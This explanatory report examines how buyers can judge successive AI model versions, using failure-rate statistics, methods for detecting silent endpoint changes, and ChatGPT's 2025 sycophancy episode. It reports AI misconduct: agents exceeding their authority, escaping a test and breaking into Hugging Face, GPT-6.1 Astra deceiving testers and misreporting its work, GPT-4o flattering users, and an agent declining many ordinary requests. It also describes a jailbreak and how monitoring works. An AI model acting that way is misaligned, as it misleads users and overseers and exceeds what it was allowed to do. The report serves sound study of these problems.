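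Vendors give some warning before they retire a model. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice and lists an earliest possible retirement date, usually a year after release. It has kept to these dates, though it sometimes retires a model on the earliest one. It retired Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, the earliest date listed in a previous copy of its *Model deprecations*. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, yet it announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the API only three months ahead, and its deprecation list gives no reason.

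### Who stays on an old version

Public data on how long customers stay with a version is hard to find. When OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would remove o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT, it described them as older models with "limited usage". By then only paying users could reach them, through a settings menu, so low usage is weak evidence about which models people preferred.

ChatGPT users have to take action to stay on the same model version. When GPT-6 arrived in the app's model menu, OpenAI moved everyone who had selected "Latest" to the new model, and only those who had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol by name stayed on it. After retiring GPT-5 from ChatGPT, OpenAI ran old conversations on newer models and warned that answers might differ. Most consumers probably change versions when the vendor decides, without making a choice themselves.

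Developers who use the API can stay on a version until it is retired, but they may then skip several versions at once. Anthropic recommends replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.8, which is four versions later. A vendor can also change its recommendation during the notice period. A reply in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows that the company first named GPT-5.5 as the replacement for GPT-5. By November it listed GPT-6.1 Sol instead. A customer who had spent the summer testing GPT-5.5 would have a record of a model that OpenAI no longer recommended as the replacement.

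### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose that a customer gives a version *n* tasks and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a clean run is *(1 − p)^n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p ≈ 3/n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* clean tasks, the customer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The table applies the rule to a firm that runs 500 tasks a day.

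| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tasks needed | Time at 500 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 14 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 20 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 16 years |

A clean run of 90 days, or 45,000 tasks, rules out failure rates above 1 in 15,000. At that rate the firm would have a failure about once a month, but it could still get through 90 days without one by luck. A clean run of a full year would lower the limit to about 1 in 61,000. A single failure during the run would raise the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks.

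Whether this is good enough depends on the failure. A firm can tolerate a badly formatted invoice once a month. If an agent might delete a customer database, the firm would want to rule out much lower failure rates, and no version lasts long enough for the firm to do that from its own experience.

The rule also assumes that the firm recognises every failure. If it notices only one in ten, 45,000 tasks with no known failures rule out only failure rates above 1 in 1,500. The firm could notice a far smaller share of failures when the model successfully deceives it. The record also covers only the kinds of task the firm has given the model, so a year of summarising contracts is little evidence of how the model would behave with access to a payment system.

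Customers could do better by pooling their records. A hundred firms of this size would run three million tasks in 60 days, and a typical version stays the newest for ten weeks. The firms would have to publish their failures, agree on what counts as one, and be sure they were all using the same configuration.

The vendor has far more evidence than any single buyer. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) calls the Instant model, ChatGPT's default at the time, the "daily driver for hundreds of millions of people". If 100 million people each sent one request a day, three million requests would arrive in about 43 minutes. OpenAI would still need a way to pick out the failures, since nobody can read that many answers. But a vendor could learn of a rare fault within days of release, while a buyer might use the version until its retirement without encountering it. How long buyers take to learn of such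 faults depends largely on whether the vendor tells them.

Testers can also avoid the long wait by creating situations in which a fault is likely. Suppose one task in 100,000 gives an agent a strong reason to exceed its instructions, and the agent does so in 48% of those cases. The firm with 500 tasks a day would see the fault about once in 14 months, which is longer than Opus 4 was available. A tester who recreates the situation would probably see it within two or three attempts. If a later model passes 100 such tests without a failure, the tester can put its rate in ordinary use below about 1 in 3 million. The firm would need some 55 years of ordinary use to show the same. The method's weak points are the assumed frequency of one in 100,000, which is hard to know, and the tester's ability to think of the right situations in advance.

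### What a predecessor's record is worth

When a new version arrives, the buyer has a long record of the old one and none of the new. The value of the old record depends on how much failure rates change between versions. Let *t* be the standard deviation of that change, and suppose that failure rates are as likely to rise as to fall. Let *v* be the variance of a single outcome, which is *p(1 − p)* when each task either fails or succeeds.

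A record of *n* tasks measures the old version's failure rate with an error variance of *v/n*. As an estimate of the new version's rate it has an error variance of *v/n + t²*, because the rate may have moved. Testing the new version directly on *k* tasks gives an error variance of *v/k*. The two are equally informative when

*k = 1/(1/n + t²/v)*.

As the old record grows, 1/*n* shrinks towards zero and *k* approaches *v/t²*, so the old record is never worth more than *v/t²* tests of the new version.

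If the failure rate is 2% and the typical change is one percentage point, then *v* is 0.0196 and *t²* is 0.0001, so the old record can't be worth more than 196 tests of the new version. The first 100 tasks in that record are worth 66 tests, and the full 45,000 from a 90-day run are worth 195. The firm in the example could gather as much evidence in its first ten hours with the new version.

If the typical change between versions were only a tenth of a percentage point, an old record could be worth up to 19,600 tests of the next version, or 39 days of work for the firm. If it were two percentage points, the limit would be 49 tests. An old record is also worth less when a customer skips versions. When changes are independent, their variances add up, so a record worth at most 196 tests of the next version is worth at most 49 after four steps, as from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.8. A customer who stays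 on a version until its retirement therefore gets a longer record of that version, but one that is less relevant to the replacement.

A buyer who has followed ten versions may know the vendor's average failure rate well, but still does not know how far the newest version's rate is from that average.

By the same calculation, after *k* tests of the new version, a buyer should give the old record a weight of (*v/t²*)/(*v/t²* + *k*). In the example, this is 28% after one day of 500 tasks and 4% after ten days. This weight affects carry-over, and therefore *q*, the share of its margin that a vendor keeps losing after customers discover a fault. If a version fails often and its successor does not, a heavy user who follows the evidence should have forgiven the vendor within two weeks. Common faults can still reduce the vendor's sales while they last, but they give buyers little reason to distrust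 later versions.

Rare, severe faults are different, because buyers cannot relearn them by use. Suppose that the failure rate is one in a million and typically changes by half its value between versions, the same proportion as before. The old record could then be worth up to four million tests of the new version. But no firm running 500 tasks a day has anything like that many, and collecting them would take 22 years. If changes of ten in a million are common, the limit drops to 10,000 tests, and even a very long clean record says little about whether the successor is safe. (These sums are rough, since a rate so close to zero has more room to rise than to fall.)

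After a disaster, a buyer cannot confirm from ordinary use that the next version is free of the fault. It may therefore be reasonable to distrust the vendor for years, or until the vendor shows what caused the failure and that it has been fixed. This means reputation should carry over between versions most strongly for the faults that matter most, provided that buyers hear about them.

### How alike successive versions are

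The value of *t* for real dispositions has to be determined empirically, and there is little evidence about it. Much of that evidence comes from system cards, developers' release reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, because these often compare the model with its predecessor.

OpenAI's models changed considerably in 2026 in how closely they followed users' requests. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in agentic coding, where a model carries out programming tasks by itself. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was better. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* describes an internal test modelled on an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-6 Astra never exceeded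 its authority in the test, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases.

Changes of 48 percentage points are almost certainly not typical, because OpenAI designed this test around a fault it already knew about and had strong reason to work on before the next release. A disposition that nobody was trying to change might have moved much less. If changes this large were typical, even an unlimited record of GPT-5.6 Sol would have predicted its successor's behavior only about as well as one test of the successor. The result does show that a well-documented bad habit can disappear from one version to the next, which is good for users but a problem for anyone relying on old records.

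Comparisons across versions are also difficult because the tests change. Nineteen days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recorded in the model's system card that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations, and it added the model's results on the updated ones. It also corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, because of a misconfiguration. A reader comparing two models has to check that both were tested on the same edition of a test. If the older model has been retired, outsiders can't run the new edition on it. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies when those models are retired. It has committed to preserving the weights of its old models and hopes to make the models publicly available again at some point.

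### A successor that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but decided in late September not to. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) summarises the reasons, which the Wall Street Journal first reported. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

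Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. This improvement may be related to the increase in unauthorised tool use, since an agent that pushes harder to finish a job has more occasions to use a tool without permission. Jain told the Journal that the two were hard to balance. A single overall score for good behaviour could have hidden the problem, because one disposition improved while another worsened.

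The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. It doesn't name the evaluations or give the scores, so people outside OpenAI can't estimate how large the change was. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to look for the cause, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use further training to reward the right behaviour.

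Customers who judged GPT-6.1 Astra by its predecessor would have been too optimistic about whether it would stay within its authority. The version number would not have helped them, because OpenAI used "6.1" both for Astra, which did not meet its bar, and for GPT-6.1 Sol, which did. OpenAI began releasing Sol on 29 September, the day after news broke that it had shelved Astra.

In this case the vendor's tests protected buyers before they had any record to learn from. OpenAI may have held the model back partly to protect its reputation, since the Hugging Face break-in had already brought it heavy scrutiny, but regulators and courts were also taking an interest. Holding the model back was commercially risky. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) reports that by the time GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on a widely used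 overall index and Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten it on some coding benchmarks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) puts the delay after the cancelled version at nearly two months, but the gap between releases was still only 75 days, close to the usual interval.

Screening of this kind makes the record of earlier versions more useful than training alone would. If a vendor discards successors that behave worse, the versions it releases will resemble each other more closely than the versions it trains, at least in the dispositions it tests for. Buyers can then infer something about a new model from the vendor's name before anyone has used it, because they know what sort of model the vendor would have refused to release.

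How much buyers can infer from a company's release decisions depends on whether it applies the same standard each time. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 despite finding that it went beyond users' intent more often than GPT-5.5, a finding it published. In September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra over a similar fault. The second regression may have been larger, or OpenAI may have raised its standard after the Hugging Face break-in. Buyers would need to know which before using the decision as a guide to the next release.

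## Measuring whether a named model has changed, 2023–2026

Customers of a hosted model have to infer from its answers whether the system behind its name has changed. Researchers began trying to detect such changes in 2023 by giving models the same tests months apart. They later developed statistical checks that can run hourly for less than a dollar a year.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made the best-known early comparison in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They put the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API. They set the temperature to 0.1, which keeps random variation in the answers low. The table gives GPT-4's results on seven of the eight tasks.

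| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counts "happy numbers" in an interval correctly | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Answers sensitive questions directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Answers opinion-poll questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answers questions that need several facts from Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Writes code that runs and passes the tests as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
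| Answers medical licensing questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

On the eighth task, a set of visual puzzles, GPT-4 improved by about two percentage points. GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction from GPT-4. On prime numbers, for example, GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2% while GPT-4 declined.

When Chen and colleagues ran each snapshot of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion questions, 2.8% of the March snapshot's answers and 7.0% of the June snapshot's answers changed between runs. Between the two snapshots, 27% of the answers changed, which is more than chance can explain.

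The differences are harder to interpret. The June snapshot of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for code only, so the website that judged the programs rejected them. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March. GPT-4 had become better at programming, but a customer's software would have broken if it fed the model's answers straight into another program.

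The results on prime numbers caused the most argument. In the first version of the paper, all 500 test numbers were prime. GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of them correctly in March and 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* repeated these figures. Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that a model could get full marks by always answering "prime". They tested both snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March snapshot nearly always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot nearly always guessed "composite". On their reading, GPT-4 was bad at the task in both months and only its default guess had changed. Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their own test, which produced the 84.0% and 51.1% in the table.

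Even the revised figures may not show that GPT-4 lost an ability. About 67% of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, the range that Chen and colleagues used, are even or end in 5. Calling those composite and everything else prime would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as GPT-4's score in March. Calling every number composite would score 50%, close to its score in June. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with factors below 30 to prevent such shortcuts. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers and found the reasoning mostly sound, so GPT-4 may have been doing more than checking the last digit, but the scores can't show whether it was.

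GPT-4's behaviour certainly changed. When prompted to think step by step, it gave answers to the prime-number questions that averaged 638 characters in March but four in June, because it had stopped showing any steps. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this. They explain that a model gets its abilities from a long and expensive first round of training that developers never repeat. Its behaviour depends heavily on fine-tuning, which is cheaper further training that developers do regularly, so behaviour can change much more often than ability.

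Many users at the time suspected OpenAI of making GPT-4 worse to save on computing, which OpenAI denied. Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence of this in the paper, and Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors made no such claim. According to Scientific American, OpenAI did concede that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse".

A reputation for good conduct depends more on behaviour than on ability, so the distinction between the two doesn't make the study less relevant to buyers. Some of the changes it found were in dispositions. When Chen and colleagues wrapped their sensitive questions in a well-known jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions), GPT-4 answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June. It also stopped explaining its refusals and only apologised. Some buyers would consider the June snapshot safer, and others would consider it less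 useful.

However, the two snapshots were openly different versions, each with its own date, and OpenAI offered both at the time of the study. The study therefore doesn't show that OpenAI changed a dated version without renaming it. It does show how much behaviour can differ between two versions sold under one product name, and a customer who used an undated alias could have moved from one to the other without choosing to.

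Successive versions of a model can judge the same work very differently. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 reviewed the same research papers. With one set of instructions, Opus 4.6 accepted 95% and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. Changing the instructions or the program that sent them moved each model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between the versions ranged from 43 to 79 points.

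### Watching the probabilities of a single token

Detecting a change behind a fixed model name requires querying the model repeatedly, which gets expensive with ordinary tests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that one project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The paper's own method costs about 14 cents a year for hourly checks of one model at GPT-4.1's prices.

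Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities for a model's most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words), usually the top 5 to 20. A token with a 50% chance has a log probability of about −0.69, and one with a 1% chance has about −4.6. One way to check whether a model has changed is to compare these numbers between two periods.

1. Send the model a prompt consisting of the letter "x". Ask for one token of output and the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates.
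2. Repeat this *N* times in each period. The numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because other customers' requests share the same batch of computation and partly because successive requests go to different machines.
3. Average each candidate token's log probability over each period. If a token is missing from a reply, use the lowest value in that reply.
4. Take the difference between the two averages for each token, ignore its sign, and average over all *K* tokens:

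   *S = (1/K) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|*,

   where *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are token *i*'s averages in the earlier and later periods.
5. Pool all 2*N* replies, split them at random into two equal groups and calculate *S* again. Do this many times. If nothing has changed, the real split into earlier and later replies should look like any random split. The share of random splits with an *S* at least as large as the real one is the p-value, and a very small p-value is evidence of a change.

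This is called a permutation test. A prompt as uninformative as "x" can work because fine-tuning on one subject usually alters all of a model's weights, which slightly shifts the probabilities for unrelated prompts.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 copies of five small models, which they had altered by fine-tuning, deleting some weights or adding random noise to the weights. They scored each detection method by how often it would rank a changed model above an unchanged one, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The new method, which uses log probabilities, scored 0.915. A 100-question algebra quiz scored 0.878 but would cost $332 a year, and a method that compares longer passages of text scored 0.670 and would cost $146 a year. The new method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All the methods were less effective at detecting LoRA, a form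 of fine-tuning that takes less compute and changes the weights far less.

They then collected log probabilities every hour for more than four months from 189 endpoints, each of which was one model offered by one of 10 providers. Because they could not find out when real changes had happened, they used a stricter rule than in the laboratory. They compared each run of 24 hourly replies with the next, and flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means that the candidates' probabilities rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so only large shifts counted.

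They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these suspected changes, 34 were on open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of these models, so many companies host them. The table groups their figures by type of provider. An endpoint-year is one endpoint watched for a year, or two watched for six months each.

| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year |
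|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six hosts of open-weight models | 151 | 31.4 | 34 | 1.1 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.3 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Chance probably doesn't explain why OpenAI's endpoints showed no changes. If they had changed as often as those of the six hosts, Chauvin and colleagues should have seen about seven changes. But the record covers only 6.9 endpoint-years. By the rule of three, it rules out only rates above about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, or one every 28 months, assuming the 19 endpoints are independent. At least one of the two changes at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, was on OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o showed no change on OpenAI's own API.

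Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The method needs log probabilities, but only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned them. Neither Anthropic nor Google was among the ten providers in the study, so it doesn't show whether the models behind the Claude and Gemini names changed.

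Averaging can also hide a fault that affects only some requests. Anthropic's infrastructure faults in 2025 affected 16% of requests to one Claude model at their worst. A fault on that scale would move the averages by only 16% of the shift in the affected replies. *S* would rise above 1.0 only if the fault changed the candidates' probabilities in those replies by a factor of about 500.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

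*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without log probabilities. At a temperature of zero, a model outputs the token with the highest score. Usually one token is well ahead, and a small change to the model doesn't affect the answer. But for some prompts, which the researchers call border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model sometimes outputs one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that only one of the two answers still appears.

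The arithmetic shows why this works best at low temperatures. If two tokens' scores differ by *δ* and the temperature is *T*, the odds between them are

*e^(δ/T)* to 1.

When two tokens' scores are tied, each token comes up half the time. If an update raises one score by 0.01, that token's share at a temperature of 1 rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a tester would need hundreds of thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the same update makes the odds about 22,000 to 1 in that token's favor, and a handful of answers is enough.

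Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues proved a general version of this. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to zero if one token is the most likely. If two or more tokens are tied for most likely, the ratio grows without limit for almost any small change to the weights. In theory exact ties should never happen, but they do in practice, probably because computers round numbers and serving a model introduces small variations.

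The tester sends random short prompts three times each at temperature zero, keeps those that produce different answers, and records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference. Later, the tester collects three answers to each prompt and checks whether the mix has changed. On altered copies of nine small models, this method scored 0.9 on the same scale as before, at a cost of about $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The next-best method that uses only the model's text scored 0.61 at the same cost.

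The researchers looked for border inputs on 131 live endpoints and found them on up to 78%. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. To avoid counting brief disturbances, they recorded a change only if an endpoint's answers stayed close to the reference for at least four days and then stayed away from it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition.

That is 2.4 changes per endpoint-year, about twice the rate at the six hosts in the earlier study. With only eight changes, the true rate could be anywhere from about one to nearly five. This trial also differed from the earlier study in using cheap endpoints and a different rule for counting changes.

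The researchers could match one of the eight changes to a public announcement. On 29 January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Customers who didn't read Together's changelog would have gone on judging the old model by the new one's output. Six days earlier, Together had redirected DeepSeek-V3-0324 to DeepSeek-V3.1. Two of the other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at different hosts, Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, which may have made the same swap.

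### The same model at different hosts

Instead of looking for prompts that suit each endpoint, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use one fixed set of prompts everywhere. Their system, Stability Monitor, sends 800 short requests per check. It converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers end up close together, and then measures how far the new answers lie from the old ones. For each prompt it calculates the energy distance,

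*2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|*,

where *X* and *X′* are answers from the earlier check, *Y* and *Y′* are answers from the later one, and *E* means the average over all such pairs. If answers from different dates are no further apart than answers from the same date, the result is zero. The system adds up the distances for all the prompts, runs a permutation test and combines the evidence from successive checks. When the evidence is strong enough, it records a change and starts again with a new baseline.

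Leshin and colleagues tested the system on models they hosted themselves. They swapped in a model from a different family, a newer version, different serving software, and weights stored at lower precision. The system detected each change at its next hourly check, but it needed 18 checks to detect a drop in sampling temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored several hosts of Kimi-K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot's own endpoint stayed the same throughout, while nearly every check at DeepInfra registered a change. DeepInfra's requests were probably reaching machines with different set-ups, since the company is unlikely to have replaced the model every few hours. The researchers acknowledge that such constant variation is hard to separate from a real change. In December, the host Parasail confirmed that it had triggered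 another alert by moving to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed.

These are selected cases, and the study doesn't give a rate across all hosts, but they suggest that who hosts a model can matter as much as when a customer uses it. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, in which a third of the Llama endpoints tested deviated from the weights Meta had published. A customer of such a host couldn't rely on the model's published record even on the first day.

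### Why OpenAI's codes change when its outputs don't

No changes were detected at OpenAI, even though the configuration codes returned with its models' replies varied. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes from a field named system_fingerprint. One dated snapshot had 37 different codes, three others had between 77 and 163, and the alias "gpt-4.1" had 223, the most common of which accounted for only 7.2% of its replies. The account, network address, prompt and settings stayed the same throughout, so the variation came from OpenAI's side.

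The two findings are compatible because the codes label the set-up that produced an answer, while log probabilities measure the output. OpenAI can run the same weights on many groups of machines with slightly different software and send each request to whichever group is free. An average over 24 replies then combines many set-ups, and it stays roughly the same from day to day if the mix does, however many codes are involved. Chauvin and colleagues' rule also allowed for each endpoint's normal variation, so a model name whose requests rotated constantly among similar set-ups wouldn't have triggered it.

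Both studies included the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in it between June and December 2025, and Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 codes for it between March and May 2026. Because the periods don't overlap, its outputs may also have shifted in spring 2026.

Customers could still have used the codes to check which snapshot an alias led to. The alias "gpt-4o" returned 121 of the August 2024 snapshot's 129 codes, while the May and November 2024 snapshots shared no codes with any other name. This fits OpenAI's documentation, which listed the August snapshot as the alias's target at the time. A customer who asked for "gpt-4o" in the spring of 2026 was therefore probably getting a model from August 2024, even though a newer snapshot existed.

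### How often a name hides a change

For snapshots that a developer serves itself, the best evidence is OpenAI's record, which shows no large shift in 6.9 endpoint-years. There are two reports of models changing while their names stayed the same, but one is weak.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) claims that OpenAI silently updated the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o between May and June 2026. The researchers used the snapshot to evaluate other AI agents and measured how its evaluations affected the agents' preferences. They found a strong effect in May and an effect of exactly zero in all eight June runs, and called a silent update "the only plausible explanation". But *EPC* (2026), which reports the same drift, states that the requests went through third-party gateways and that nobody had repeated the test on OpenAI's own API.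 A gateway could have sent the requests to a different model. Getting exactly zero in every June run might also point to a fault in the experiment.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports drift in a Claude 4.6 model, although Anthropic promises in its documentation that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". One component of the bias halved while a related one stayed the same. In June the model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs, but when the researchers later tried to restore the original conditions, it reasoned first in every run. They think the serving software caused the change, and customers have no setting that would fix it. This evidence is more convincing than the GPT-4o claim because it identifies a specific change, but it comes from one study of one model.

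The evidence suggests that third-party hosts' endpoints change detectably between 1 and 2.5 times a year on average. The median version stays the newest in its line for ten weeks. If changes come at random, between about a fifth and two-fifths of endpoints would change in that time. Some hosts are much steadier than others, so the average is a poor guide to any one host. Customers could ask a host for its changelog, but Lambda's and Nebius's replies suggest that some would refuse to explain a particular change.

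None of these studies monitored a consumer app. The tests need control over settings such as temperature, or access to log probabilities, and an ordinary ChatGPT user has neither. A vendor can also change an app's system prompt without changing the API. In 2025, the version of Grok on the social network X ran with modified system prompts on three occasions, and tests of xAI's API might not have detected the changes. Nobody knows how often app vendors make smaller changes of this kind, because the only known cases are those that users noticed or vendors admitted.

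In *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026), Anthropic's command-line agent, run with its default alias, "opus", declined to act in 32% of cases drawn from a forum about building computers. When researchers named a specific version, Opus 4.7, it declined in 7–11% of cases, as it did through the API. The paper attributes most of the gap to the agent's instructions and tools, which is a little puzzling because the named version ran in the same agent. Whatever the cause, someone who tested the model through the API would have underestimated how often the agent declined by default.

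### From a detected change to a changed disposition

A detected change may not affect how a system treats its users. A hardware change caused Parasail's alert. In one of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected at the host Chutes, the tokens' names changed but their probabilities stayed the same. This probably reflected a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. Together's redirect to another model could easily have changed how often the system flattered users or refused requests, but the tests can't show whether it did. They compare the probabilities or wording of a few tokens, and nobody has worked out what a change in the reply to the prompt "x" implies about honesty.

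Detecting a change in a model's disposition requires measuring that disposition directly, which takes a lot of data. Suppose a model flatters users in 10% of relevant conversations and an update raises this to 15%. A tester would need about 680 scored answers from before the update and 680 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual significance level. Few studies report the smallest change they could reliably detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work on drift, including the 2023 study of GPT-4, and finds that none of it reports this figure.

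The cheap tests can still show when the expensive one is worth running. A firm that checked a model every hour could learn of a large shift within a day or two, considerably shortening the detection lag. But it would need to have measured the model's dispositions beforehand, because customers can't test a configuration after the provider has replaced it.

The same review describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one API name. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. This is closer to a change in disposition than anything the monitoring studies detected. The name was an alias, so OpenAI may have pointed it to a newer snapshot. Because they tested only twice, the reversal could have happened at any time in between.

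## ChatGPT, 2025–2026

The monitoring studies left out consumer apps, so evidence about changes in ChatGPT comes mainly from its users and from OpenAI's own notes. Three of OpenAI's changes to the app drew enough attention to compare. In April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering to users. In August 2025 it removed GPT-4o and then brought it back. In October 2026 it made the free model less flattering and, by OpenAI's own measurements, less accurate.

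### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model's name stayed the same each time. In a note on the August 2024 update, OpenAI told users that it would like to explain exactly how the answers had changed, but that measuring and describing such changes was still an area of research.

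Each update involved further training. OpenAI first shows the model examples of good answers. Then the model writes its own answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, although each had looked beneficial by itself.

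An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.4 and 0.8. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.64 to 0.56. At 30% it still wins, by 0.61 to 0.59, but at 40% the flattering answer wins by 0.62 to 0.58. Starting from 20%, two changes that each added ten percentage points to the ratings' weight would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would train the model to favor the flattering answer.

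Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general problem: models learn to exploit quirks in the people who rate them instead of giving better answers. ChatGPT's memory feature may have made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### What OpenAI knew before the launch

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version, including tests of its behaviour, generally looked good. The safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

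Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, thought this one felt slightly off. None explicitly reported flattery, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for a while, but its launch process included no test for it. The company relied on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

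The A/B test resembles the market argument on a small scale. Customers tried a better-behaved product and a worse-behaved one, and their reactions favoured the worse one. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, suggests why. The company had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may enjoy a compliment at first and tire of it with repetition, but a thumbs-up records only their first reaction.

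Averages also hide rare but serious failures. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a trial with 50,000 conversations would contain about five such failures, too few to noticeably change an average. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If each had one conversation, about 50,000 would go badly wrong in a week at the same rate.

### How users noticed

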